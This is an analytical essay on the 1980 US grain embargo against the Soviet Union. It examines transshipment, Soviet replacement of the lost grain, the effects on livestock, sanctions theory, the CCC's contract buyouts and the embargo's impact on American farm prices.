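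The day after Carter announced the embargo, Agriculture Secretary Bergland said that the government would do everything it could to prevent transshipment but that there was no way to stop it. He guessed that 3 million tons would reach the Soviet Union this way.

Commerce had planned only to investigate allegations. USDA wanted closer monitoring, so it set up an office with one full-time and two part-time employees to collect shipping reports and rumours of illegal sales. A separate group of officials from USDA, Commerce, the State Department and the CIA shared information and received Navy reports on grain ships leaving American ports and arriving at foreign ones.

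Tracking grain ships worked reasonably well against illegal direct shipments from the United States to the Soviet Union. The State Department said that officials tracked most grain ships, though not all, and that this was enough to discourage exporters from attempting such shipments. GAO agreed that tracking was the main reason few ships, if any, made the direct voyage illegally.

American officials could not follow the grain after it was unloaded at a foreign port. Large ports in northern Europe routinely received grain for other countries and reloaded it onto barges and railway wagons. Once American corn was mixed with other corn in a silo, nobody could tell the two apart by sight. Laboratory tests could identify the variety, but the United States had no legal power to take samples in a foreign port. It depended on the local government and foreign grain companies to say where the grain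 had gone.

By the end of December 1980, the Commerce Department had received 15 allegations, most of them about transshipped grain or soybeans. It had closed 12 without proving a violation and was still investigating three. USDA officials thought some transshipment had probably happened but could not say how much. The lack of proven cases is weak evidence either way, because the government had little ability to prove violations. If a lot of grain got through and USDA's figures missed its final destination, the Soviet import shortfall was smaller than USDA's figure of 6 million tons.

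Traders also had less reason to break the law because they could get the same result legally. The embargo did not cover Eastern Europe. Poland could import American corn and so need less grain from the Soviet Union, or it could import the corn while another Eastern European country sold its own grain to Moscow. To stop this, the United States would have had to limit its sales to every country that traded grain with the Soviet Union.

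### The rule of June 1980

American grain companies also traded grain from other countries through subsidiaries abroad. In January 1980 they agreed with the administration that these subsidiaries would not sell this grain to the Soviet Union. The government dropped this restriction on 20 June.

Dale Hathaway, the under secretary of agriculture for international affairs, explained the decision to the Senate Agriculture Committee five days later. He said exporters had already sold the uncommitted grain from the 1979 world crop, so none was left to keep from Soviet buyers. Other exporting countries had told Washington that they had policies to limit their sales to normal levels. They had also complained that the American subsidiaries, which usually handled much of the grain from Canada, Argentina and the European Community, were shipping less than normal.

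If those governments were limiting sales, the rule changed only which company earned the money from each shipment. Argentina's government was not limiting its companies' sales, however, and there the rule gave Soviet buyers access to more traders with ships and storage. Canada and Argentina sold much more grain to the Soviet Union after June, but the 1980 harvests and the high prices the Soviet Union paid would have encouraged them to do so anyway. The available figures do not separate the rule's effect from these other causes.

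The rule hurt the embargo politically because American companies could now sell Argentine corn to the Soviet Union while American farmers could not sell their own above the limit. Members of Congress immediately introduced several bills to end the embargo, and the Heritage Foundation wrote that the decision gave the impression that the embargo was already over.

### Soybeans, stocks and meat

The Soviet Union replaced soybeans more easily than corn. It lost about 1.1 million tons of American soybeans and soybean products, according to GAO, and USDA estimated that other countries replaced all of it. The United States had not persuaded those countries to limit sales of soybeans or other substitute feeds. Lipovsky and colleagues' figures imply that Soviet soybean imports, with meal and oil converted to their equivalent in beans, were about 1.9 million tons in both 1978–79 and 1979–80.

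Before the embargo, the Soviet Union imported mostly whole soybeans. Afterwards it bought mainly soybean meal and oil, chiefly from Brazil and the European Community. The Community grew few soybeans and was the world's largest importer of them, and American exports to the Netherlands rose during the embargo. European mills may therefore have crushed American beans and sold the meal to the Soviet Union. Officials would have found this even harder to trace than whole grain, since GAO noted that processing made it hard to track a crop's destination.

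The meal may also have saved grain, because Soviet feed was short of protein. USDA estimated that this shortage made farms use 20 to 35 percent more feed than necessary to produce beef and pork. The Soviet Union also used more hay, forage and manioc, a starchy root. GAO could not measure how much of the lost grain these feeds replaced, but thought the embargo might have made Soviet feeding more efficient.

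Before the embargo, the Soviet Union relied mainly on stored grain to cover shortfalls. USDA already expected it to draw 16 million tons from its stocks in 1979–80 because of the poor harvest. In January 1980 USDA estimated that the embargo would add 3 million tons to this, but it later lowered that figure to 1 million. These are estimates because the Soviet government kept the size of its stocks secret. Hathaway thought the country was down to its "bare-bones" reserves. If so, it could not use stocks in the same way in the embargo's second year, and it relied more on imports.

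The Soviet Union imported 184,000 tons of meat in 1978. Imports had already risen to 611,000 tons in 1979, before the embargo, according to USDA figures reproduced by the Heritage Foundation. They reached about 700,000 tons in 1980, or about 2.5 kg per person, according to GAO. Most of the increase was therefore a response to other problems, such as the poor harvest. The Christian Science Monitor's *The grain embargo did pinch the Russians* reported in April 1981 that meat imports had more than tripled, which is true only in comparison with 1978. The increase of about 90,000 tons in 1980 was small compared with the 600,000 tons of meat production that the CIA had thought the Soviet Union could lose because of the embargo if farms kept their herds.

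### Did the Soviet Union replace 15 million tons?

When Reagan lifted the embargo in the spring of 1981, its opponents were claiming that the Soviet Union had replaced about 15 million of the 17 million embargoed tons. The Christian Science Monitor reported the claim but argued that it understated the harm to the Soviets. USDA's figure was much lower, partly because it measured something else.

| Estimate | Period | American grain lost (million tons) | Replaced (million tons) | Shortfall (million tons) |
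|---|---|---|---|---|
| USDA | July 1979 to June 1980 | 12 | 5.7 | about 6 |
| State Department | October 1979 to September 1980 | 17 | 8–9 | 8–9 |
| Claim by the embargo's opponents | Not stated | 17 | 15 | 2 |

The State Department gave GAO only the shortfall, so the replacement figure in that row is the 17 million tons minus the shortfall. By that figure, the Soviet Union appears to have replaced about half of the lost grain, whichever twelve-month period is used.

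The opponents' figure of 15 million tons included grain that the Soviet Union had stopped exporting to its Eastern European allies, which could buy from the West instead. This left more grain for Soviet farms, but USDA did not count it because it was not an import. The opponents also made their claim 16 months into the embargo, so it may include grain that arrived after USDA's period ended. Non-American suppliers sold the Soviet Union 12.3 million tons more in 1980 than in 1979, so 15 million tons is plausible if it includes the reduced exports. But that figure would measure the increase over 1979, when the Soviet Union needed less foreign grain, so it does not show that Soviet buyers got almost everything they wanted.

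The Monitor's main objection was that the replacement was the wrong kind of grain. About 13 million of the 17 million embargoed tons was corn for feed, while the newspaper said the replacement was mostly wheat. Canada's sales to the Soviet Union were indeed about four-fifths wheat in the years for which Lipovsky and colleagues give a breakdown, but Argentina sold mainly corn and sorghum in the first months.

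Soviet farms could feed wheat to animals, as they had in 1970. They could also feed Soviet wheat to animals while mills used imported wheat for bread. But wheat was more expensive than corn. For 1980, Abbott and colleagues used prices at the Soviet border of about $197 a ton for wheat and $150 for coarse grains, so each ton of wheat bought in place of corn cost nearly a third more.

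## How much did the embargo hurt the Soviet Union, and could a tighter one have done more?

The embargo made the Soviet Union pay more for grain, but it had little effect on how much Soviet farms fed their animals or how much meat Soviet households ate. In January 1980 USDA predicted that farms would feed livestock 5 percent less grain that marketing year than they would have without the embargo. By February 1981 it had lowered that estimate to 2 percent. A tighter embargo could have done more damage, especially if the other exporters had joined it, but it probably would not have made the Soviet Union withdraw from Afghanistan.

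### Feed, meat and milk

In January USDA had expected the loss of 9 million tons of imports to cut livestock feed by 6 million tons. GAO reports a later estimate of a 2 percent cut, or only about 2.5 million tons. Even after counting the extra grain the Soviets took from their stocks, another 2.5 million tons of the import shortfall remain unexplained, so these estimates are rough.

Soviet farms fed their livestock 1 million tons more grain than in the previous year, but they had more animals to feed. State and collective farms began 1980 with record numbers of cattle and poultry, according to *The Partial Suspension of Grain Sales to the USSR* (1980), an appraisal by University of Minnesota agricultural economist Willard Cochrane nine months into the embargo.

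| Product | 1979 output | Soviet goal for 1980 | USDA's October 1980 estimate for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meat (million tons) | 15.5 | 15.7 | 15.2 |
| Milk (million tons) | 93.3 | 95 | 91 |
| Eggs (billion) | 65.6 | 67.6 | about 67.6 |

Meat output fell by about 2 percent and milk by a little more. Egg output rose, apparently because poultry farms got feed before other farms did. USDA blamed the fall in milk partly on the embargo, but also on poor hay and forage, the small 1979 grain crop and two years of decline in dairy farming.

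Carter had told Congress that farms would have to slaughter animals they could not feed. Some did, but USDA reported in October that livestock numbers had held up. Cochrane found that herds grew more slowly between January and September than in the same months of any of the previous five years. Meat output on state and collective farms was higher through May than a year earlier, but the total through August was 4 percent lower. He suggested that farms were slaughtering lighter animals because feed was short, and that some managers were delaying slaughter in the hope of getting more feed.

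The Christian Science Monitor reported in April 1981 that average slaughter weights fell 5 percent for cattle and 8 percent for hogs between 1978 and 1980. This fits Cochrane's explanation, but the comparison starts before the bad harvest of 1979, so it does not separate the effect of the embargo from that of the weather.

Soviet consumers ate about 58 kg of meat each in 1980, about the same as in 1979, because the government imported a record amount. Planners had promised 63 kg by 1980, according to the Heritage Foundation, but consumption was only 58.9 kg in 1979, so they were going to miss the target even without the embargo.

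The average does not reflect shortages in the shops. The Heritage Foundation reports that meat appeared in state shops in January and February, when farms short of feed slaughtered animals, and became scarce again in March. In some places people could buy beef only at high prices in the markets where collective farms sold their surplus. Cochrane quotes a U.S. News and World Report article saying that strikes had drawn attention to acute shortages of meat and dairy products. The embargo may have made these shortages worse, but some Soviet towns had already gone without meat in 1969.

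The poor harvest reduced Soviet grain supplies far more than the embargo did. By Cochrane's figures, the Soviet Union had 250 million tons of grain available in 1978–79 and 209 million in 1979–80. Without the embargo, it would have had 215 million in 1979–80. The embargo therefore accounts for 6 million tons of the 41-million-ton fall, or about a seventh.

### What the replacement grain cost

State Department officials told GAO that the embargo made Soviet ports less efficient, raised the price of imported grain and left farms with a worse mix of feed. GAO agreed about the prices and thought the ports might have been overloaded. Cochrane writes that Soviet buyers had to get their grain from many small suppliers, which congested the receiving ports and raised transport costs.

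The Heritage Foundation cites testimony from American intelligence sources that the Soviet Union spent at least $1 billion more on grain than it would have paid for American grain in 1979. That seems too high to be the effect of the embargo alone. Soviet buyers imported about 20 million tons from other countries in 1980, so the extra cost would be about $50 a ton. Argentina, which bargained hardest, apparently got only about $10 a ton more than the American price. Some of the $1 billion probably came from a general rise in grain prices after 1979, and some from buying wheat in place of cheaper corn.

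The Soviet Union also saved money on the grain it did not import. At the 1980 border price of about $150 a ton for coarse grains, 6 million tons would have cost about $900 million. The embargo may therefore have had little effect on Soviet hard-currency spending on grain, though the Soviet Union got less grain for the money.

The damage to the feed mix is harder to judge because extra soybean meal made up for some of the missing corn.

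Alex McCalla, an economist who led a 1986 study of the embargo for USDA, later told the farm news service Agri-Pulse that it "probably increased the cost to the Soviet Union but didn't make them go hungry".

### Six million tons or eight to nine?

USDA estimated a smaller import shortfall than the State Department did, mainly because the two departments counted over different periods. Cochrane's table, based on USDA data, shows where the 6 million figure comes from.

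| Soviet grain imports (million tons) | Expected without the embargo | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 1979, all suppliers | 16.9 | 16.9 | 0 |
| January–June 1980, from the United States | 15.3 | 3.1 | −12 |
| January–June 1980, from other countries | 5.3 | 11.5 | +6 |
| January–June 1980, all suppliers | 20.6 | 14.6 | −6 |

The State Department used the agreement year, which ended in September 1980, so it counted nine months of the embargo instead of six. In those three extra months the Soviet Union could have received about 5 million more tons of American grain, and the department's figures imply that it replaced about half of that. Both estimates come to a shortfall of about 1 million tons a month. The Heritage Foundation attributes both figures to USDA and treats them as covering different years.

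GAO preferred USDA's period because it follows the harvest and because the statistics on Soviet feed use covered the same months. The State Department's period better measures how much of the promised American grain the Soviets failed to replace. But the extra loss it includes came in July to September 1980, at the start of a marketing year in which Soviet imports reached a record. State Department officials thought the embargo reduced imports less in that second year than in the first.

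USDA officials called the embargo's effect minimal, while State Department officials called it significant. Both departments had reasons to read the figures as they did. Vance had argued for the embargo as Secretary of State, and USDA had to answer to farmers who hated it. In July 1981 USDA, by then under Reagan, told GAO that the embargo appeared "only minimally effective" and pointed out that his administration had revoked it.

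Both estimates also assume that Soviet ports could have unloaded the missing grain, which some officials doubted. The size of the usable harvest was uncertain too. The Heritage Foundation reports that USDA normally deducted at least 10 percent from the official Soviet harvest figure for waste, and 13 to 15 percent in wet years. For the 1979 crop, deducting 15 percent instead of 10 lowers the estimate by about 9 million tons, more than the whole shortfall the embargo caused.

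The 1980 harvest was poor as well. USDA estimated it at 189 million tons, according to GAO, while the Christian Science Monitor reported that the Soviet Union had needed about 235 million to carry out its livestock plans. USDA officials expected Soviet farms to feed animals 8 million tons less grain in 1980–81 than the year before, a drop of about 6 percent. They attributed the drop to the harvest and low stocks, since they expected the ports to be working at capacity already.

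The Monitor's April 1981 article claimed a much larger effect for the embargo. It argued that the 1979 harvest had turned out far worse than officials expected in January 1980, and that without the embargo Soviet buyers would have come back for another 15 to 20 million tons. But officials already knew about the harvest in January, when Carter told Congress that it was 48 million tons below plan. The extra purchases would also have raised Soviet imports to 50 million tons or more, far more than the country had ever imported.

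### Punishment or inconvenience?

Most people who examined the evidence agreed that the embargo did modest harm, but they disagreed about whether it was enough. In August 1980 The Christian Science Monitor's *Why grain embargoes never work* conceded that Soviet meat production might have dipped slightly but said the Soviets had been "merely inconvenienced". J. B. Penn, who headed economic research at USDA in 1980 and travelled the world asking grain buyers whether the embargo was leaking, told Agri-Pulse that the Soviets "probably got all they needed". Cochrane thought the embargo had caused the Soviet government and its citizens "more than a little inconvenience" and gave the policy "passing, if not high, marks".

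*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), the best-known study of sanctions, measures success by whether the target changed its policy. It gives each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the government imposing the sanctions got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplies them and counts 9 or more as a success. An earlier edition found that sanctions succeeded in 34 percent of cases. According to the National Academies' *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000), the study is cited both by people who think sanctions work and by people who think they don't.

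The grain embargo scores poorly by this method if its goal was a Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan. The last Soviet troops left in February 1989, almost eight years after Reagan lifted the embargo. Even if the withdrawal earned the top score of 4, the embargo would count as a success only if its contribution scored at least 3, which seems hard to justify. But Carter had not expected a withdrawal. A more modest aim was to discourage a move into Pakistan or Iran. The Soviet Union did not invade either country, but there is no evidence that it planned to, so this does not show that the embargo deterred it.

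Nossal (1989), who studies sanctions as punishment, notes that policymakers sometimes embrace sanctions eagerly but are just as quick to dismiss their effectiveness. In Carter's case these attitudes are less contradictory than they sound, because a government can want to punish an offender even when it does not expect the offender to change. By that standard the embargo achieved something, since the Soviet Union paid more for its grain.

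The political scientist David Baldwin objects that scholars debated endlessly whether sanctions work but rarely compared them with military force, diplomacy or propaganda. Sanctions that achieve little may still be a president's best choice if the alternatives are worse. In January 1980 one alternative was to go ahead and sell the Soviet Union a record 25 million tons of grain while its army occupied Afghanistan. An unsigned essay on the history site Chrontime criticizes the embargo but concludes that such sales would have embarrassed Carter and calls the embargo "an unhappy necessity". Cochrane thought the United States needed to tell the Soviets that it strongly disapproved, and that the embargo "beat saber rattling".

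This is the best argument for the embargo, but it only shows that Carter had reason to make some sacrifice, not that withholding grain was a better choice than, say, an Olympic boycott alone. The embargo also became a weaker signal after June 1980, when Washington let American companies sell foreign grain to the Soviet Union.

### Would a tighter embargo have hurt more?

According to the Chrontime essay, a country can use food as a weapon only if its government controls its own exports, it can keep other sellers from replacing them, and the loss of food hurts the target. Robert Paarlberg also studied the embargo as a test of food power in *Lessons of the grain embargo* (1980) and in a chapter of his 1985 book called *Testing Food Power*. The book pairs the embargo with the American use of food aid to pressure India in 1965–67.

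The Heritage Foundation argued that the United States itself had done most to weaken the embargo, because Carter exempted 8 million tons of grain. It pointed out that the United States had supplied about 15 million tons in the marketing year of the embargo, three times as much as Argentina, and that other countries did not have much more than 12 to 13 million tons to sell.

Cochrane's figures show the flaw in this argument. The Soviet Union received 15.3 million tons of American grain in that marketing year, but 12.2 million arrived before January, much of it before the invasion. In its first six months, a total American embargo could have stopped at most the 3.1 million tons that arrived between January and June 1980.

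The table below uses these figures to estimate how much a tighter embargo could have cut feed in that half-year. The lower percentages are based on the feed reduction per ton of lost imports in USDA's final estimate, and the higher ones are based on the reduction per ton in its January forecast.

| What the exporters do, January–June 1980 | Soviet import shortfall (million tons) | Loss of feed over the marketing year |
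|---|---|---|
| What happened | 6 | 2% |
| The United States sells nothing, and others replace as much as they did | 9 | 3–5% |
| The United States keeps the exemption, and others replace nothing | 12 | 4–7% |
| The United States sells nothing, and others replace nothing | 15 | 5–8% |
| No country sells any grain | 21 | 7–11% |

Ending the exemption would have done at most the damage that USDA had expected from the partial embargo. Getting the other exporters to limit their sales would have done more, so those sales explain the embargo's small effect better than the exemption does.

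A tighter embargo could have done much more harm in the second year. Soviet stocks were low, the harvest was poor again and the country imported about 34 million tons of grain. That equaled more than a quarter of the grain its farms fed to livestock, so they would have had to slaughter large numbers of animals if every exporter had stopped selling. If only the United States had stopped, the Soviet Union would have lost only about 8 million tons and could have replaced some of it. The Heritage Foundation cited a USDA estimate that the Soviet Union could get no more than 20 to 25 million tons from other countries that year, but it got about 26 million.

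The foundation thought Washington could have brought the other exporters into the embargo, and it wanted to limit sales to Eastern Europe too. It suggested making Argentina choose between loans from the International Monetary Fund and selling grain to the Soviet Union, and making Australia choose between American military spare parts and larger grain sales. It also noted that Canada depended on American industrial goods. Such threats might have worked on some governments. But one purpose of the embargo was to persuade allies to stand with the United States against the invasion, and threatening to withhold spare parts from Australia would have been a poor way to win its support.

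Daniel Drezner's *Serious About Sanctions* (1998) gives another reason for doubt. He found that sanctions by a group of countries tend to work when an international organisation such as the United Nations orders them. Without that backing, they are less likely to succeed than sanctions by one country alone, because the target waits, expecting the group to fall apart. His example is the grain embargo. He writes that Argentina's sales encouraged several European countries, and then Australia and Canada, to break their promises, though USDA thought these countries had kept them in the first year. The United Nations could not have ordered an embargo in 1980 because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council.

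### Would a longer embargo have worked better?

The embargo lasted less than 16 months, and a longer one would have hurt the Soviet Union more in some ways and less in others. As stocks ran down, Soviet farms would have had less grain to fall back on after another bad harvest. The Chrontime essay argued that a well-enforced embargo could do lasting damage to Soviet livestock because bad weather would eventually come when stocks were low. It said that good weather had saved the herds in 1980, but that year's harvest turned out to be poor. The Soviet Union's greatest need for foreign grain came in 1981–82, after Reagan had lifted the embargo.

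A longer embargo would also have given farmers in other countries more time to plant for the Soviet market. Cochrane expected the embargo to have less effect in its second year because other exporters were becoming less willing to cooperate and more grain would leak through third countries. He expected other producers, including Soviet farmers, to increase their output if the embargo went on for long or became total. The Heritage Foundation, which wanted to continue the embargo, conceded that the United States could probably use grain as a weapon only once in two or three years before the Soviets found other suppliers.

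*The Economics of Export Embargoes* (1987), which models the grain embargo, found that its success depended partly on how long people expected it to last. If Soviet planners expected it to end soon, they could run down grain stocks and keep their herds. If they expected it to last, they had more reason to sign long-term contracts elsewhere, and Argentina signed one in 1980. They also had reason to expect an early end, because on 3 July 1980 Reagan, then the Republican candidate for president, endorsed congressional efforts to lift the embargo.

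The case for a longer embargo is stronger for fertilizer than for grain. On 25 February 1980 the Commerce Department also stopped American phosphate exports to the Soviet Union. Drezner lists superphosphoric acid, a concentrated phosphoric acid used to make fertilizer, among the goods in which the United States had a near monopoly, so the Soviets could not replace it as easily as corn. But the Heritage Foundation expected a phosphate ban to take two or three years to reduce Soviet harvests, and Reagan ended the ban after 14 months. American companies also kept selling phosphates to Poland and Romania, which could have passed them on to the Soviet Union.

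### Would more harm have changed Soviet policy?

If the United States had persuaded every exporter to join the embargo and had kept it in place for years, Soviet households would have eaten much less meat. Soviet leaders had reason to worry about that. The Heritage Foundation thought that scarce meat and high prices could cause uprisings like the recent ones in Poland. But the leaders would still have had to decide whether more meat was worth withdrawing from Afghanistan.

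Drezner's theory in *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) suggests that the Soviets would have refused to give in. He argues that a government under sanctions considers both the immediate cost and how giving in would affect its next dispute with the same country. This matters little between friends, who expect few serious disputes, but a concession to an adversary makes the target look weak and may strengthen the other side. Governments therefore impose sanctions more readily on adversaries than on friends, but adversaries concede less.

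The Soviet Union expected to need imported grain in most years, and the United States was the largest seller. If Soviet leaders had withdrawn from Afghanistan to get grain, they would have shown later American presidents that cutting off grain worked.

Drezner's predictions also depend on how much more the sanctions cost the target than the country imposing them:

| | Little expectation of future conflict | Strong expectation of future conflict |
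|---|---|---|
| Target loses much more | Significant concessions | Moderate concessions |
| Target loses only a little more | No attempt at sanctions | Minor concessions |

The grain embargo cost the Soviet Union little, so the theory predicts minor concessions at best. If every exporter had joined, the cost would have been higher and the theory would predict moderate concessions. Those might have included a promise not to send troops into Pakistan, but a full withdrawal from Afghanistan was a much larger demand. Drezner defines economic coercion as pressure tied to a stated demand, and Carter never told the Soviet Union what it would have to do to get the grain back.

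The closest test of a total, multilateral embargo came ten years later. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United Nations imposed sanctions that all of Iraq's major trading partners supported. Drezner writes that they cost Iraq about half of its prewar national product, more than any other sanctions of the century. Iraq still kept all of Kuwait until an American-led coalition drove its army out. A grain embargo could not have cost the Soviet Union nearly as much, even if every exporter had joined.

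Sanctions against Rhodesia had a similarly weak record. Britain imposed sanctions in 1965, when the country's white minority government declared independence, and the United Nations made broad sanctions mandatory in 1968. The government lasted until 1979, and the Cato Institute (1985), which generally opposes trade restrictions, concluded that sanctions did not seem to have contributed much to its fall.

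Drezner's main example of success is an American dispute with a friend, Israel. In 1991 the United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees until Israel stopped building new settlements in the occupied territories. Israel's prime minister refused and lost the 1992 election, and his successor agreed to a freeze. The sanctions cost Israel much less than sanctions cost Iraq, but the demand was smaller and clearer, and Israel did not have to fear that the United States would use the concession against it in a later conflict.

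A harsher embargo might even have helped the Soviet government at home. The Chrontime essay suggests that Soviet citizens might have accepted austerity as a patriotic duty once the country was back in open confrontation with the United States. The party could also have used the embargo as an excuse to give up its expensive meat programme without admitting that state farming had failed.

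## What did the embargo cost the United States, and what changed after it was lifted?

The embargo cost the US government at least $475 million in losses on export contracts that it bought from grain companies and resold for less. The government also spent about $978 million on wheat and corn to keep them off the market, and it raised its price guarantees to farmers. Farm prices dropped in January 1980, but economists disagree about whether the embargo did farmers any lasting harm. Reagan ended it in April 1981 and got nothing from the Soviet Union in return. Soviet buyers kept getting most of their grain elsewhere for several years, and Congress made another food embargo much harder to impose.

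### Taking grain off the market

The day after Carter's speech, Agriculture Secretary Bergland estimated that without federal help the embargo would cut farm income and farm exports by about $3 billion each in 1980. Carter had ordered USDA to protect farmers, but according to GAO, USDA officials had less than a day to work out how. They reasoned that prices would recover if the government removed as much grain from the market as the embargo had kept in the country.

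The Commodity Credit Corporation (CCC), USDA's lending and buying agency, first used existing programmes. Farmers could borrow a fixed sum per bushel, called the loan rate, with their crop as security. If the market price stayed low, they could keep the money and give the CCC the grain, so market prices seldom fell below the loan rate for long. The CCC raised the loan rates for wheat and corn but left them well below early January prices.

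The CCC relied mainly on the farmer-owned reserve. Farmers who put grain into the reserve got a loan and storage payments, but paid a penalty if they sold the grain before the national price reached a set level. On 8 January the CCC raised that level, increased the storage payments and waived the first year's interest on corn loans. It expected farmers to put in about 9 million tons of corn, as much as the embargo had stopped.

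By the end of March, farmers had put 4.3 million tons into the reserve. Officials at the Commodity Credit Corporation (CCC) blamed the rules, because only farmers who had left some land idle in 1979 could join, and just 20 percent of corn farmers had done so. The General Accounting Office found that this did not explain the shortfall. In January the CCC had surveyed most of the eligible farms, which held 17.4 million tons of eligible corn but planned to put only 4.6 million into the reserve. After Congress let other farmers join in April, they added only 1.2 million tons.

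The CCC therefore had to buy grain itself. Its officials had resisted this because government stocks would compete with the reserve. Between February and June 1980 it signed 43,929 contracts with farmers and country elevators for 4.1 million tons of corn and 4.2 million tons of wheat. Removing enough corn from the market took about six months, and officials admitted that the delay had slowed the recovery in prices.

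GAO thought the CCC had also paid too much. For most of the grain, the CCC paid 10 to 50 cents a bushel more than the local market price it had calculated, a total of $56.7 million extra. Some of this covered rising prices and farmers' storage costs, but officials estimated that more than half was an incentive to sell. GAO argued that farmers with a serious surplus should not have needed an incentive. USDA replied that it had to buy a lot of grain quickly in a depressed market.

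GAO also thought the CCC had bought the wrong wheat. All the embargoed wheat was hard red winter, a bread wheat grown mostly on the southern and central plains. Farmers offered the CCC enough of it to fill the whole purchase, but a third of what it bought was other kinds, which angered growers in Kansas. USDA explained that it wanted the wheat for food aid, which uses all kinds. Some of the wheat was also of poor quality. In April the CCC offered a fixed price in each county and deducted only 9 cents a bushel for grade 5, the lowest grade it meant to accept. Since the offer was 19 to 44 cents above the market price for the best grade, farmers got more for grade 5 wheat than local buyers were paying for the best.

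### Buying out the exporters

The grain companies could no longer fill their Soviet contracts, but they had already bought most of the grain or hedged it, using the futures market to protect against a change in price. On Sunday 6 January they told CCC officials that they would have to dump grain on the market or cancel purchases from farmers and elevators, and that some of the companies would go bankrupt. They brought no supporting documents, but the officials believed them. USDA's general counsel decided the same day that the CCC could legally buy the contracts if farmers were the main beneficiaries. Vice President Mondale, who had argued against the embargo five days earlier, announced the purchase on 7 January.

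The CCC took over each contract at its sale price, minus the exporter's normal profit. It deducted more if the exporter had not yet bought the grain for its Soviet sales, since that exporter could now buy it more cheaply. The CCC also paid $163 million to postpone delivery on most of the contracts. It bought 202 contracts from 13 companies and resold almost all of them through weekly bidding between 27 March and 7 August 1980. The table shows GAO's figures and the loss as a share of cost, calculated from them.

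| Commodity | Quantity (million tons) | Cost, including delayed delivery ($ million) | Loss ($ million) | Loss as share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | 8.9 | 1,344 | 256 | 19% |
| Wheat | 4.3 | 870 | 144 | 17% |
| Soybeans | 0.7 | 217 | 53 | 25% |
| Soybean meal and oil | 0.4 | 121 | 22 | 18% |
| Total | 14.4 | 2,552 | 475 | 19% |

The original owners bought back 76 percent of the grain and soybeans for less than the CCC had paid them. The agreement also required the companies to honour their earlier purchases from farmers and elevators, many of them made at higher prices, so the gain on the contract offset a loss on the grain. GAO could not tell whether the gains exceeded the losses.

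GAO thought that the CCC had acted reasonably in deciding so quickly, but that it should not have committed $2.4 billion on the strength of oral claims. It had two more specific complaints:

- The CCC did not need to buy the soybean contracts, on which it lost about $75 million including meal and oil. The embargoed soybeans were 1.2 percent of the 1979 crop, so farmers would hardly have noticed if the exporters had dumped them all. USDA answered that the purchase helped to steady grain prices.
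- The CCC ignored profits that the embargo created on other sales. A company that had promised soybeans to a Japanese buyer in December, for example, and had not yet bought them could do so in January at the lower price. USDA's inspector general wanted to deduct such gains, but the CCC accepted the exporters' argument that they had nothing to do with the Soviet contracts.

By mid-1981 the inspector general had found only about $5 million in total deductions for profits and uncovered Soviet sales by companies whose contracts had cost $1.7 billion.

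The total cost is uncertain because the CCC still owned the grain it had bought from farmers. It expected to spend $141 million on storing, handling and moving that grain by September 1981. If it then sold the grain for what it had paid, the government would have lost about $616 million on the two programmes. That is roughly $100 for each of the 6 million tons by which USDA thought the embargo had cut Soviet imports in the first year. Some estimates, including one in GAO's *Long-Term Bilateral Grain Agreements With the Soviet Union and China* (1989), exceed $2 billion, but they do not subtract what the CCC recovered by reselling the contracts. Lipovsky and colleagues found no estimate of what the higher loan rates cost.

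GAO recommended that USDA plan for any future embargo. The department, by then under Reagan, replied that such planning was extremely difficult, if not impractical, because nobody could predict what the weather, harvests and prices would be when an embargo began.

### What happened to farm prices

Prices fell as soon as the markets reopened. Corn in Chicago dropped from $2.62 a bushel on 3 January to $2.30 on 10 January, or about 12 percent. In Agri-Pulse's *Trump tariff war fallout recalls Soviet grain embargo aftermath*, Penn, the USDA research chief in 1980, recalled that "prices just tanked" while grain was "piling up in the street". Grain traders told Lipovsky and his colleagues that elevators filled up and that they had to pay for idle barges and railway wagons.

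The drop was brief, and by 5 February wheat cost more than before the embargo and corn only slightly less. Wheat in Kansas City then fell again, from $4.29 on 15 February to $3.74 at the end of March. Exporters and some USDA officials partly blamed the CCC, which was holding contracts for 13 million tons of wheat and corn while its officials debated what price to wait for. Traders did not know when that grain would reach the market. The CCC began selling the contracts in May, and prices started to rise the same month, helped by a drought in the main grain states.

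The drought, high interest rates, record exports and a January forecast of a record corn crop all affected prices in 1980, and GAO said it could not separate the embargo's effect from theirs. The Congressional Research Service suggested in January 1981 that the embargo might have helped in the end, because after the drought American livestock producers would probably have paid sharply higher prices for feed if 17 million more tons had gone to the Soviet Union. Those higher prices would have benefited grain farmers, so this does not count against their complaint.

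The staff of the International Trade Commission tried to measure the effect by running regressions, which estimate how much of the change in one quantity goes with changes in others, on monthly data for exports of wheat, corn and soybeans and the prices farmers received for them. The embargo had no statistically significant effect, meaning one unlikely to be due to chance, in any of the 14 regressions. Commissioner Paula Stern thought that federal aid and new export markets had probably cancelled out the short-term damage. The other three commissioners, Alfred Eckes, Veronica Haggart and Seeley Lodwick, rejected the analysis because on average it left 46 percent of the variation in prices and exports unexplained.

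The three commissioners were right that these results do not prove the embargo had no effect. The staff could easily have missed a fall of a few percent because so much of the variation was unexplained. The government also began its aid within days of the embargo, so monthly figures mostly reflect the combined effect of the two. They are evidence that farmers did not suffer a large and lasting loss of income after the aid, but they provide little evidence of what would have happened without it.

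### Did the embargo cause the farm crisis?

In the 1980s farm income and land prices fell, and many indebted farmers lost their land. Some farmers blamed the embargo. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Embargoes, Surplus Disposal, and U.S. Agriculture* (1986) concluded that embargoes had not caused the crisis, and that recession, high interest rates and the strong dollar were the more likely causes. It found that the 1980 embargo had barely changed the total amount the United States exported, and that federal aid had more than made up for any immediate damage to farmers. The timing supports this, since farm exports reached a record $44 billion in 1981 and fell to $37 billion in 1982, after the embargo had ended.

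Bookins made the strongest objection while accepting most of these findings. In *Domestic Policy Response Caused Long Term Damage*, an article from early 1987, he agreed that the aid had protected farmers in the short run but argued that it had later hurt their exports. During 1980 the government raised the wheat loan rate 36 percent, from $2.35 a bushel to $3.20. When Congress wrote a new farm law in 1981, it started from the higher rate and set a minimum of $3.55 for the 1982 crop. Congress had also raised the guaranteed price used to calculate payments to wheat farmers, from $3.40 to $3.63.

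Those increases affected the world price because the United States was the largest exporter. American farmers had little reason to sell wheat for less than the $3.55 they could get from the government, so the loan rate helped hold up the world price. Canadian, Argentine and European farmers could plant more and sell just below it. The dollar was also rising, which made American wheat even more expensive for foreign buyers.

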